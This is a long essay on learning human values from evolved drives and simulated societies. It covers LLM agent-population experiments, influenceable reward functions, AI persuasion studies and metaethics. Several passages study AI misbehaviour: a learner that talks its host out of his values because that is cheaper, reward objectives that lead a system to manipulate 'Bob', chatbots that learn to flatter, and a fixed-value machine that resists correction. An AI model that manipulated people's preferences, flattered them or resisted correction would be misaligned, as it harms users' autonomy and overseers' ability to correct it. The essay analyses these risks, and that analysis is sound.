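Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people may agree now only because they haven't reflected for very long.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose each new argument moves a society's values one step in a random direction. Two societies that start together will typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 arguments and about 141 steps apart after 10,000. Suppose instead that, before each step, their shared drives pull both societies a tenth of the way back to where they started. They will then typically stay about three steps apart, however many arguments they hear.

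Much of the dispute about convergence is over the strength of that pull, which is probably greater for some values than for others. Thirst and love of one's children pull strongly, but it is difficult to see what drive would settle whether a simulated mind has rights. A reader of *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* cites this as a question on which people from nearly the same culture disagree. An AI that followed one side might fill the universe with happy simulated people, and the other side would see only worthless computers.

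A chaotic system can still have such a pull. The weather is chaotic, but London never reaches 40°C in January. Dearnaley likewise doubts that cultures settle at a fixed point, and thinks the best we can hope for is a region they tend to stay in. If he is right, simulated histories could show the rough range of values human societies stay within, but not where in that range a particular society would end up.

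### Parallel worlds of pop music

Salganik, Dodds and Watts created parallel social worlds with real people in a 2006 experiment, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

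Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight worlds, and these participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. The worlds therefore had the same songs and the same kind of people, and differed only by chance.

Popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. The second time, people who could see the download counts saw the songs in order of popularity, which made success more unequal and harder to predict.

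A song's quality, which the researchers measured by its popularity among independent listeners, also affected its success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the popularity figures that people saw. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole.

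The results support a modest form of path dependence by showing that groups of people with similar drives and original tastes can end up with different favourites. Values may follow the same pattern, with strong drives protecting a few of them in every history and chance having more influence over the rest. This analogy could mislead in either direction. People may follow the crowd more easily in music than in morals, because downloading a song is free and commits them to nothing. But the participants visited once and couldn't discuss the songs with one another, whereas people learn their morals over many years from parents and friends. Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is far stronger in real markets than it was in their experiment.

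The experiment also can't show whether people's tastes changed. A high download count may have led participants to try a song they would have liked anyway. And the independent listeners didn't represent human taste without culture, since they had grown up listening to other music.

### Societies of language models

Language models make it easy to run many artificial societies. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of only its last five games and wasn't told it belonged to a group.

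All four of the tested models settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents. They settled on some letters much more often than others, even though two of the models had shown no significant preference in their first choices. The bias developed as the agents accumulated different memories.

In tests with only two letters, M and Q, an agent that remembered one particular pair of failed games chose M about 85 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in its memory, it chose Q only about 45 percent of the time, though without a bias between the letters it would have chosen Q about 85 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this gave one letter an advantage in later games.

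Even if hospitality appeared in 80 percent of simulated histories, people might not be inclined towards it. Ashery and colleagues show that a group can regularly reach an outcome that none of its members favoured at the start. They also found that a large enough minority of agents that never changed their letter could convert everyone else, and that the minority had to be larger when the existing letter was one that tended to win. A value might therefore be common in simulated histories partly because it is hard to replace.

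The result can also depend on who meets whom. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran a similar game 432 times with 16 agents, each playing only with its three neighbours. They compared eight arrangements of these links and three lengths of memory. Groups with more centralised or clustered links consistently kept more competing letters in use. With a longer memory, these groups settled sooner, though often with several letters still in use, whereas decentralised groups settled more slowly. Anyone simulating a counterfactual society would therefore have to get right who meets and talks to whom, as well as people's drives.

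Both teams say they are studying language models in their own right, not as stand-ins for people. The letters were also arbitrary, so no agent had a reason to resist the majority. A person who thinks slavery is wrong doesn't change her mind just because doing so would help her coordinate with her neighbours.

Other researchers have given their agents differing values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,200 characters from real people's answers to the World Values Survey. Each character had a background and a position on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Three language models played these characters in about 4,000 conversations between people from different cultures, on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age.

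From the outset, more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values. Only 2 to 7 percent drifted substantially over repeated conversations. By the end, many moderate characters had moved towards traditional and survival values, and some combinations of values that are rare among real people had become much too common. The initial mismatch may arise partly because it is hard to judge someone's values from what they say about water limits. But if most characters start with the wrong values, the history of their society can't show how people with the assigned ones would have changed.

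A simulated society could behave realistically for the wrong reasons. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that different social processes can produce groups of language models whose behaviour looks the same. Suppose everyone in a simulated village shares food. They might have learned to share from one another, or the people who shared might have stopped dealing with those who didn't. A researcher could rerun the simulation without one of these processes, which nobody can do with a real village.

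Checking a simulator against real history would still be difficult. Suppose one simulator predicted that slavery would end in 90 percent of histories and another predicted 50 percent. Slavery mostly ended in our history, which fits both predictions and favours the first only slightly. Islands that related peoples settled separately would provide a few more cases, at least for the periods when they had little contact with one another. A simulator that started with the first settlers and reproduced the range of customs that later developed on the islands would deserve some trust, though more for its predictions about small farming and fishing communities than about industrial ones.

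## What if the learner changes the values it is learning?

A machine that acts on what it has learned about people's values can change those values, unlike one that only reads about people or simulates them. Suppose a machine's goal is to satisfy the host's values, whatever they are, in a country where strangers no longer arrive hungry. It could search for people who would enjoy dinner at his table. Or it could spend a few years gently persuading him to prefer evenings by himself, and then leave him alone. Either plan would give him what he wants in the end, but the second would take less effort.

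People's values can change, and some of the changes depend on what the machine does, so the goal of satisfying those values doesn't specify a single target. Dearnaley calls this the problem of mutable values. He compares the machine to a vehicle that steers by a magnetic compass but has a strong magnetic field of its own, and so might drive in small circles.

### Why the machine wouldn't protect the old values

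AI theorists often argue that an intelligent agent will protect its own goals. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone killed and can foresee that he would kill after taking it. By the same reasoning, one might expect a machine that serves human values to guard them against change.

But the machine's goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they are, so the goal stays the same when the values change. Dearnaley's analogy is a man who wants to wear the latest fashions. He replaces his clothes every year, but his goal doesn't change. If he also edited a fashion magazine, he could save money by declaring his existing clothes fashionable.

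If a designer instead gave the machine a list of today's values, Gandhi's reasoning would lead it to protect the list, even from people who wanted to revise it after careful thought.

One reader of Dearnaley's work doubts that a very intelligent machine would let human values drift into something worthless. The reader argues that it could at least cure some diseases, prevent anyone from building a rival and switch itself off. That seems right if the machine already cares how people's values change. But a machine that aims only to satisfy whatever people want at the time has no such concern, and more intelligence wouldn't give it one.

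### Where to measure from

Dearnaley thinks a learner should discount values produced by damaging people in ways that others could recognise, such as addicting them to heroin, terrifying them with threats of eternal torture or lying to them. But this rule doesn't settle which other changes are acceptable, because values can also be shaped without damaging anyone, as in ordinary upbringing. To tell a legitimate change from one that is merely convenient for itself, the learner seems to need to compare it against a set of values that its own actions can't alter.

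If any upbringing produces "true" human values, perhaps it is one in the conditions in which humans evolved, in a band of hunter-gatherers on the African savannah. But people who grew up that way would have had no reason to form a view on patents or organ donation. Hunter-gatherer cultures also differ greatly from one another, so the learner would still have to choose one.

Another candidate is whatever people would value today if AI had no influence on them. These people don't exist, so nobody can survey them, and it is unclear what their world would be like. If their governments had banned AI, they would probably be more cautious than we are, and their caution would affect their other values. If they had AI systems designed not to influence anyone, the systems would probably influence them anyway. Chess programs, for example, have changed how people think about chess without being designed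 to.

Values recorded just before the arrival of advanced AI would be much easier to study, since people have left so many documents and videos. But these people would have had little experience of later choices, such as whether to edit their children's genes or copy a mind into a computer. Sotala's landowners similarly had little experience of aeroplanes. The record would also preserve the prejudices common at the time.

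The reader who doubted that a very intelligent machine would let values drift also defends fixing them at that point, arguing that learning new facts should change only instrumental values. A man who despises a foreign people because he thinks they are barely human may change his mind when he meets them, but perhaps he valued human happiness all along and was wrong about who was human. If all good changes are like this, a machine could fix people's terminal values now and let their beliefs improve. But people do seem to acquire new ends, as Rigoli and Lennon argue. Someone who never wanted children may have a daughter and come to love her for her own sake, and few parents would say that they had only corrected a factual mistake.

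A softer version would let values move but charge for the distance:

score = satisfaction of present values − λ × distance from the values on record

The distance might be the share of moral questions on which the two sets of values lead to different answers. If λ is 0, the record has no effect, and if λ is very large, nothing may change. Dearnaley doesn't propose a way to choose a number in between, because testing one would require predicting how societies with advanced AI develop.

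Averaging values over time would avoid relying on a single date, but it mainly adds a delay. If values drift steadily in one direction, their average over the past 50 years drifts just as fast, about 25 years behind. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would be steadier. Dearnaley estimates that about one in 14 of these people is alive now, so most of the weight would go to the dead, including many whose values left no trace.

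### The genome as an anchor

The last candidate is the set of innate drives that the human genome encodes. Dearnaley assumes that the relevant genes have changed little since our species appeared. If so, it hardly matters whether the learner uses the gene pool of 2025, that of 1700 or an average of the two. Researchers can sequence genomes, so they can also store and check this reference point. Persuasion can't alter it either. A machine could talk the host out of hospitality, but that wouldn't change the sympathy he was born with or the sympathy his children inherit.

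A learner might change the values it is learning, and this is the main argument for treating innate drives as preserved, meaning that the designer forbids the learner to revise them. The argument holds even if drives are no wiser or more authentic than culture. For example, a liking for sugar is a poor guide to a good diet, but a machine that sells sweets can't create that liking.

The genetic anchor is loose because, by design, it leaves open everything that culture decides, such as how much freedom to give up for social cohesion. It is also harder to use than to store, because a genome doesn't list what people want. The learner would have to work out what people with those genes would approve of, which depends partly on how they grow up.

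Genetic engineering creates a more serious problem because it lets people, or machines advising them, change the reference point itself. In his first example, Dearnaley assumes for the sake of argument that psychopathy is mainly genetic and affects 2 to 4 percent of people. If parents could have the responsible genes edited in infancy, he expects that the large majority would want to, and that no psychopaths would be left within a few generations. A learner would then stop counting the wishes of a group whose values had differed sharply from everyone else's. Dearnaley thinks he would approve, but admits to feeling squeamish.

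In his second example, people edit out the readiness to see enemies in war as less than human. To avoid being defenceless, they keep a version that appears only in response to a group that has done it first. Many people would welcome both changes. But a series of welcome changes could lead, over generations, to people who cared about nothing we care about.

Brain implants would undermine the anchor differently, because they could make the genome a bad guide to what people want without changing it. A woman with ordinary genes and the right implant might care mainly about making paperclips. Any children she had would be born with ordinary drives, and would keep them until someone gave them implants too. Dearnaley sees no clear limit to such changes other than the laws of physics.

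A designer could respond by fixing the reference point to today's human genome, however people later change themselves. This would work, but it would give the generation that built the machine what Dearnaley calls "a posthumous veto". If future people had edited away the pleasure of keeping kittens, the machine would still try to fill their homes with kittens. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, unless researchers had solved corrigibility, the problem of making a system accept correction.

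### Dearnaley's compromise

Dearnaley wants to avoid both giving the present generation that veto and leaving human values without any anchor. He ends with a compromise he calls evolved-values learning, which he describes as a guess that needs far more thought. The learner would satisfy the values people hold at the time. If two courses of action satisfied those values equally well, it would choose the one that better suited people's evolved instincts.

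Edited genes could count as part of those instincts only if people with them would do at least as well as an evolved species in some natural environment, using only Stone Age technology. He allows for humans adapted to the sea or to another planet, as well as to the savannah. He chooses Stone Age technology because people who can survive with so little can also survive with more, and because they could rebuild if civilisation collapsed. Values from an implant would almost never count.

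Dearnaley's example of removing the genes for psychopathy fails the test, because a population of trusting people would be easy to exploit if psychopaths reappeared. The learner would therefore have to keep counting the wishes of a minority that no longer existed, which Dearnaley himself finds inconvenient. His other example, the change to warfare, passes because he thinks groups that dehumanise only in retaliation would survive competition with groups like ours.

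The test seems to measure the wrong thing. Dearnaley elsewhere separates what people value from what helps them reproduce, but here he uses survival to decide which new values count. An edit that made people more ruthless towards weaker neighbours might pass, while one that made them readier to risk their lives for strangers might fail. He would answer that evolved values matter morally because they are a proxy for what a species needs, whereas a designer could have given an implant any values. That is a stronger reason to distrust implants than to reject a kindness that people chose after long thought.

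The tie-break may also fail to help because it applies only when two options score equally. Suppose that finding guests would satisfy 95 percent of what the host wants, while persuading him to like solitude would satisfy 100 percent of what he would want afterward. The machine would then choose persuasion without considering his instincts. The rule against damaging people wouldn't protect him either if the persuasion were patient and truthful.

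Dearnaley has remained worried. He later estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that humanity aligns its machines successfully and still loses everything it now values, through many small changes that each seemed good at the time. He gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a measure of his concern.

### Rewards that change

A formal version of the problem doesn't need superintelligence or gene editing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. They replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ. Here θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule for what happens next becomes:

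T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action *a*, taken in situation *s* with a person in state of mind θ, leads to situation *s′* and state of mind θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. The model does not specify which θ to use when evaluating each step, so designers have to decide that by choosing an objective.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone each day. If it shows him the theories today, he will be a believer tomorrow. Otherwise, he will be ordinary. Ordinary Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. As a believer, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the system plans for three days. The table compares two plans under the eight objectives the researchers examine.

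| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Leave him alone | Influence him daily | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Influence |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
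| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, with no influence allowed | 30 | Forbidden | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob today, ignoring later days | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Both Bobs, neither of whom may lose out compared with inaction | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer trusts | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |

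The first two objectives reward manipulation. Under real-time reward, Bob's objection on the first day subtracts 100 points, but he awards 100 points on each of the next two days. Final reward does not count his objection. The next five objectives protect him from manipulation.

The same numbers also fit a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she hates being nudged, but when she is energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Under the five objectives that led the system to leave Bob alone, the trainer doesn't nudge Diana. Under the two that led it to manipulate Bob, it does. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Carroll and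 colleagues add that nudging Diana may not be right either, since she might be entitled to her rest.

Privileged reward can handle both cases if someone first decides which version of Bob and Diana to trust. Carroll and colleagues put CEV in this category because it gives authority to the people we would be if we knew more and thought faster. That classification seems fair, and it means CEV needs an argument for trusting those people before the formalism can be useful.

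Companies already train AI systems in ways that roughly match these objectives. Rewarding a recommender system for each click resembles real-time reward, because the system has already influenced the person who clicks. Training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply is closer to final reward, which may be one reason chatbots learn to flatter.

A shorter planning horizon helps in Bob's case. Over two days, real-time reward gives 20 points for leaving him alone and 0 for influencing him, so the system leaves him alone. But a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to use clickbait, even if clickbait makes readers trust the site less and so lowers later rewards. Judging everything by a person's original values also has risks. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but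 he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

One objection is that the result depends on the numbers. If ordinary Bob dreads becoming a believer, perhaps he should score it at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own score to match, and the two Bobs could keep raising their scores indefinitely. A better objection, which they acknowledge, is that their model can't directly represent people's views about how they change. Tired Diana might say that she doesn't feel like moving but wants to be someone who exercises. Ordinary Bob would presumably say nothing similar about conspiracy theories. Asking them would distinguish the two cases, just as it distinguishes an addict who wants to be rid of his craving from one who doesn't mind it. It wouldn't help if the system had already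 influenced the person's views about change.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and turned from asking what people prefer to asking how their preferences should develop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and makes how people's judgements change part of the design goal. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argued the same year that alignment means regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences. This is a more realistic aim than leaving people untouched, but it requires deciding which influences are good, a judgement Carroll and colleagues found they couldn't avoid.

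### How persuasive are AI systems?

This matters more because recent experiments suggest that AI systems are already good at changing people's minds, at least in short conversations. In Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt's *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems competed in text conversations against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

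The AI system's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could tie with it when it had to write at human speed and length. If so, that is somewhat reassuring, because learning facts is normally a good reason to change one's mind. But an AI system can select which facts to mention, and someone who hears forty true points on one side and none on the other may end up worse informed about the question as a whole.

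A company that wanted a persuasive AI could build one deliberately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had 76,977 people each talk with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The study compared eight prompting strategies and tested three methods of further training meant to make the models as persuasive as possible.

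Commercial influence can be strong too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose a book in one of five versions of an experiment. Random choice would have led 20 percent of them to pick a sponsored book. In one version 22.4 percent did, and in another 61.1 percent did. A learner that inferred people's tastes from the second group's choices would mistake the effects of a sales campaign for what readers like.

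Buying a book or changing one's mind about a policy falls far short of acquiring a new terminal value. The host might lose an argument about hospitality and still set a place for a stranger the next day. To find out whether a machine could make him stop caring about hospitality, researchers would have to follow people who talk to the same system every day for years and compare them with similar people who don't. That comparison gets harder as fewer people go without such a system.

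## Would values inferred this way have any authority?

Suppose a learner could work out exactly what the host and his neighbours most deeply value. We could still ask why anyone should act on the result. Most of the proposals leave the argument unstated, but it seems to go like this:

1. People have certain innate drives.
2. Their deepest values come from those drives.
3. What people most deeply value ought to guide anyone who acts on their behalf.
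4. So the values that come from innate drives ought to guide anyone who acts on people's behalf.

The evidence for the first premise is good for drives such as thirst but poor for a specific drive behind hospitality. The conclusion depends mainly on the third premise, which doesn't mention drives. If hospitality is one of the host's deepest values, anyone acting for him has as much reason to respect it as his love of his children, even though he learned it. Drives may help a learner find people's deepest values, but under this argument an innate value has no more authority than an equally deep learned one.

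### Do people's deepest values come from their drives?

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street defends a careful version of the second premise. She lists judgements that people in most times and places accept, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return a kindness. People could in principle believe the opposite, but ancestors who harmed whoever helped them would have left few descendants. She adds that chimpanzees also seem to feel that another animal's help calls for help in return.

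Street thinks people inherit basic tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than moral judgements themselves. She thinks these tendencies influence the judgements people later make. People can reject a tendency once they notice it. But if humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel they ought to kill another male's young, and the mothers wouldn't hold it against them. Street expects the considered moral views of such creatures would differ from ours in a similar way. She calls her evolutionary account speculative, though she thinks its outline is fairly certain.

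This supports the claim that our values would be different if our drives were different. But they would also be different if our cultures were, so it doesn't follow that the deepest values come from drives alone. "Deepest" could also mean either the oldest values or the ones people would give up last. Hunger is older than any political cause, but a hunger striker cares more about the cause, so in the second sense some of the deepest values may be cultural.

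### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740, David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. A learner's report on the host would contain only claims about what is. However detailed the report was, it wouldn't imply that anyone should give him what he values unless we added something like the third premise.

Dearnaley, who defines human values as evolved adaptations, replies that he is only describing a target. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he asks philosophers to read his "should" as shorthand for what humans tend to think one should do. Sometimes he uses it as an engineer would, to mean that a design would please the customers. He says he isn't a moral realist, meaning he doesn't believe in moral truths that hold whatever people think.

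The reply works if the aim is only to describe human values, just as a tailor can measure a customer's waist without deciding whether he ought to be thinner. But building a powerful machine to pursue those values is an action, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" reappears when someone asks whether to build it. Dearnaley also makes a moral choice, though a generous one, by treating all of humanity as the customers.

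Getting from what someone wants to what should be done is easy in ordinary cases. A lawyer doesn't need a theory of value to serve her client's wishes, because that is her job. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise suggest that there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, as long as it can significantly affect only the owner. But they don't think a system that could shape humanity's whole future should follow one person's whims.

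Facts about evolution also don't settle whose interests count. Dearnaley argues that fairness evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, so people would be mistaken to extend moral concern to a machine they could instead design to serve them. He presents this as practical advice rather than a moral claim. One reader replied that any sentient being's suffering matters, whatever evolution favours. Evolutionary history could support the reader's view. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds only because their ancestors had no such minds to cooperate with, in which case the bias would be no evidence that digital minds matter less.

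Dearnaley doesn't entirely avoid "ought" himself. He thinks every ethical system comes out best by its own criteria, so people have to compare systems by some looser standard, such as their moral intuitions. He then says they have a duty to reflect and choose the best system they can, which is sensible but seems to go beyond description.

### Evolutionary debunking

Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species does grow there), but you have lost your reason for holding it. Dale and Saad adapt this example from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. In these arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It gave us some of our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, not because they were correct.

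Street argues against realists, who believe that some things are valuable independently of every attitude we have or would have after reflection. A realist has to explain how these independent truths about value relate to the evolution of our values, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to the truth about what is valuable, we could have arrived at that truth only by luck. A realist could reply that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street answers that we can only test a value against our other values, which evolution has influenced too. She compares this to trying to clean something with dirty tools.

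The realist can say instead that evolution helped us to see moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street prefers a simpler explanation. Just as pulling your hand away from a hot surface protects you, returning favours would have brought our ancestors more help, whether or not it was independently true that they ought to return them. She argues that this explanation assumes less, is clearer, and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

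Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so evolution poses no new problem for them. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a third common reply, that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. The dispute is still open, but Street has at least shown that realists need to explain why evolved values would be accurate.

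The second premise of the argument for following inferred values is very close to the first premise of Street's argument against realism. The more successfully a learner traced people's values to their drives, the more evidence it would give to someone who wanted to debunk those values. This should worry a designer who hoped to discover independent moral truths by studying drives, but one who only wanted to know what people value could mostly ignore it, because debunking a value doesn't show that nobody holds it.

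Dale and Saad think even the second designer must take debunking seriously, because people may want their values to respond to evidence about where those values came from. Suppose the host distrusts everyone from the next valley, then learns that he would have felt the same about any group that dressed differently. He might be glad to lose the distrust. Narrow arguments like this seem more convincing than attempts to debunk all values at once. Philosophers have used narrow arguments against retribution, selfishness and the belief that human interests matter more than those of other animals.

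An AI system could also overreact. Dale and Saad describe one that learns to discount people's bias towards their own group and then discounts their love of friends and family too. Inverse reinforcement learning probably wouldn't prevent this, since there is no large, uncontroversial record of people reasoning well about such arguments. Dale and Saad would rather have a system that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, provided that people can correct it later.

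### Drives that nobody should serve

Some of the drives look like bad guides, such as the rage on Sarma and Hay's list and the dominance and tribalism that Dearnaley's critic warned about. The critic adds that concern for all humanity developed late and seems obvious mainly to people like twenty-first-century Californians, and that technologically advanced groups are still destroying one another.

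Defenders can reply that sympathy and fairness are innate too. Dearnaley notes that researchers have documented a sense of fairness in several social primates. Experiments on whether babies prefer helpful puppets are weaker evidence of innate concern for others than people once thought, but that concern probably has some innate basis. If so, cultures that teach concern for everyone are extending a drive that people already have.

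That answers anyone who thinks universal concern goes against human nature, but it doesn't show that the drives favour universal concern. Suppose the hungry stranger comes from a village that raided the host's village last year. Sympathy inclines the host to feed him, and hostility inclines the host to turn him away. A preacher could appeal to the sympathy and a warlord to the hostility, and both drives are innate. Even if the learner found that hostility was stronger in 60 percent of hosts, this would help it predict how many would turn the stranger away, but wouldn't establish whether they should.

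The learner needs another standard to choose between the drives. It could serve only the drives that people are glad to have, or only those it can satisfy without hurting anyone else. Both rules are attractive, but somebody has to defend them as moral principles. Universal concern is also no less valid for having developed late, since surgical anaesthesia came even later and most patients want it.

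### Asking a better-informed self

Some philosophers would strengthen the third premise by replacing what people value with what they would want if they were better informed. In a well-known version from his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances, and reasons perfectly about how to achieve A's ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their needs differ. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

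In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, although Lonnie would find them unpleasant. Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and that Lonnie-Plus's preference is only a sign of those facts.

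That helps the case for studying drives, because facts about people's innate needs would be part of what makes something good for them. It also explains why a craving can mislead. But Lonnie already wants to feel better, so the adviser only has to correct his choice of drink. Telling the host whether to care more about guests or his children is harder, because he may know all the relevant facts and still be torn.

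Railton acknowledges that the idea may not be definite enough, because an adviser might end up with different desires if he learned the same facts in a different order. Railton thinks we can often predict how one new fact would change someone's desires, and that we might reach A+ through a series of such changes. But he calls it a "big 'if'" whether the order would leave the end result unchanged.

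The philosopher David Enoch raised another objection in 2005, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of these theories by the writer Gwern. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it that time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if our desires make things good, it is unclear why we should improve the desires first. Railton can answer this more easily than most, since he thinks the adviser detects facts about what is good for Lonnie. The objection is harder to answer if the adviser's preferences themselves make things good.

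### Comparing lives from different cultures

Ana could have grown up to be a nun in a remote convent or a trader in a busy port. An adviser has to know what both lives are like to say which would have been better for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that relying on such an adviser is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism* sets out the options he considers.

The adviser could study both lives without living them, but there may be things about a life that she can learn only by living it. If she lived them one after the other, she would enter the convent remembering the port, and her experience would differ from that of a nun who had never left. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, but then she might prefer the convent as a nun and the port as a trader. If she recovered all her memories at the end, she would still have to judge the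 two lives with some particular set of tastes.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks why the adviser's opinion should matter to Ana even if the adviser could form one. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had lived every possible life might have little in common with Ana. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about who to become, so the theory can take these ideals into account. That helps if Ana already has such ideals, but the nun and the trader may have different ones.

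Loeb (1995), in *Full-information theories of individual good*, raises the practical objection that learning enough could take lifetimes. Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful machine wouldn't have our limits. Gwern also thinks Sobel asks too much by requiring an adviser who never errs, since almost any moral theory would fail that test. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that Gwern summarises, proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting rough answers, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. To use an example from one of Gwern's readers, people can tell that Alice's day with a good book is better than Bob's day of being beaten up by baboons without living both.

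These replies work for easy comparisons but not for hard ones, and choices between cultures are often hard. Another of Gwern's readers suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and some the other, the two lives may be incomparable. That seems right for the nun and the trader, and it fits Dearnaley's view that human values leave some outcomes unranked.

The same problem affects verdicts from counterfactual societies. Each person in a simulated history has lived in only one culture and judges the others from there. Averaging the opinions of a thousand such people doesn't supply the experience of other cultures that each of them lacks. If nearly every society condemned letting children starve, that verdict would still carry considerable weight, because this comparison is closer to Alice and Bob than to the convent and the port. A vote of 550 to 450 for more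 privacy should carry much less.

The verdicts also have a weaker connection to the person they concern than an ideal adviser's would. Lonnie-Plus is at least a version of Lonnie. The host might reasonably wonder why he should listen to villagers from a history in which he was never born. They could point out something he had missed, such as a cruelty his own village no longer notices, but he should change his mind because of the cruelty, not because they outvoted him.

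### Which origins to identify with

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson ties authority to the question of which of the influences that shaped you are part of you. At one extreme, you could embrace every influence, including accidents that affected some past choice. At the other, you could see yourself as a product of natural selection, of both genes and ideas, and treat as an error anything that won't help your descendants succeed in the long run. Hanson finds the first hard to accept and sees no principled position in between, so he leans towards the second.

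*On Evolved Values* makes the related prediction that, if evolution continues for long enough, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants, because creatures that pursue this goal directly should outcompete the rest. It acknowledges that people may instead pursue the values they already have, but then people like them will make up a shrinking share of the future. For example, if a woman spends her life building bridges for others and has no children, fewer people in the future may be inclined to build bridges.

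This might be a good prediction, but it doesn't give reproduction any authority. A reader of *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* asks us to choose between two futures. In one, our descendants are mouse-like rodents that aliens carry all over the galaxy. In the other, a smaller number of intelligent descendants live only on Earth. The rodents are more successful by Hanson's standard, but most people would choose the second future. If so, they care about what their descendants are like as well as how many there are.

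Another reader sees no problem with holding values that depend on accidents of biology, time and place, because they are still the reader's own and no external standard makes it a mistake to apply them to a strange future. By this reasoning, values that people get from their culture can be fully their own. Similarly, someone who grew up in Lisbon speaks Portuguese because her parents lived there, but Portuguese is still her own language, and it would be odd to say that her real language is the innate ability to learn one.

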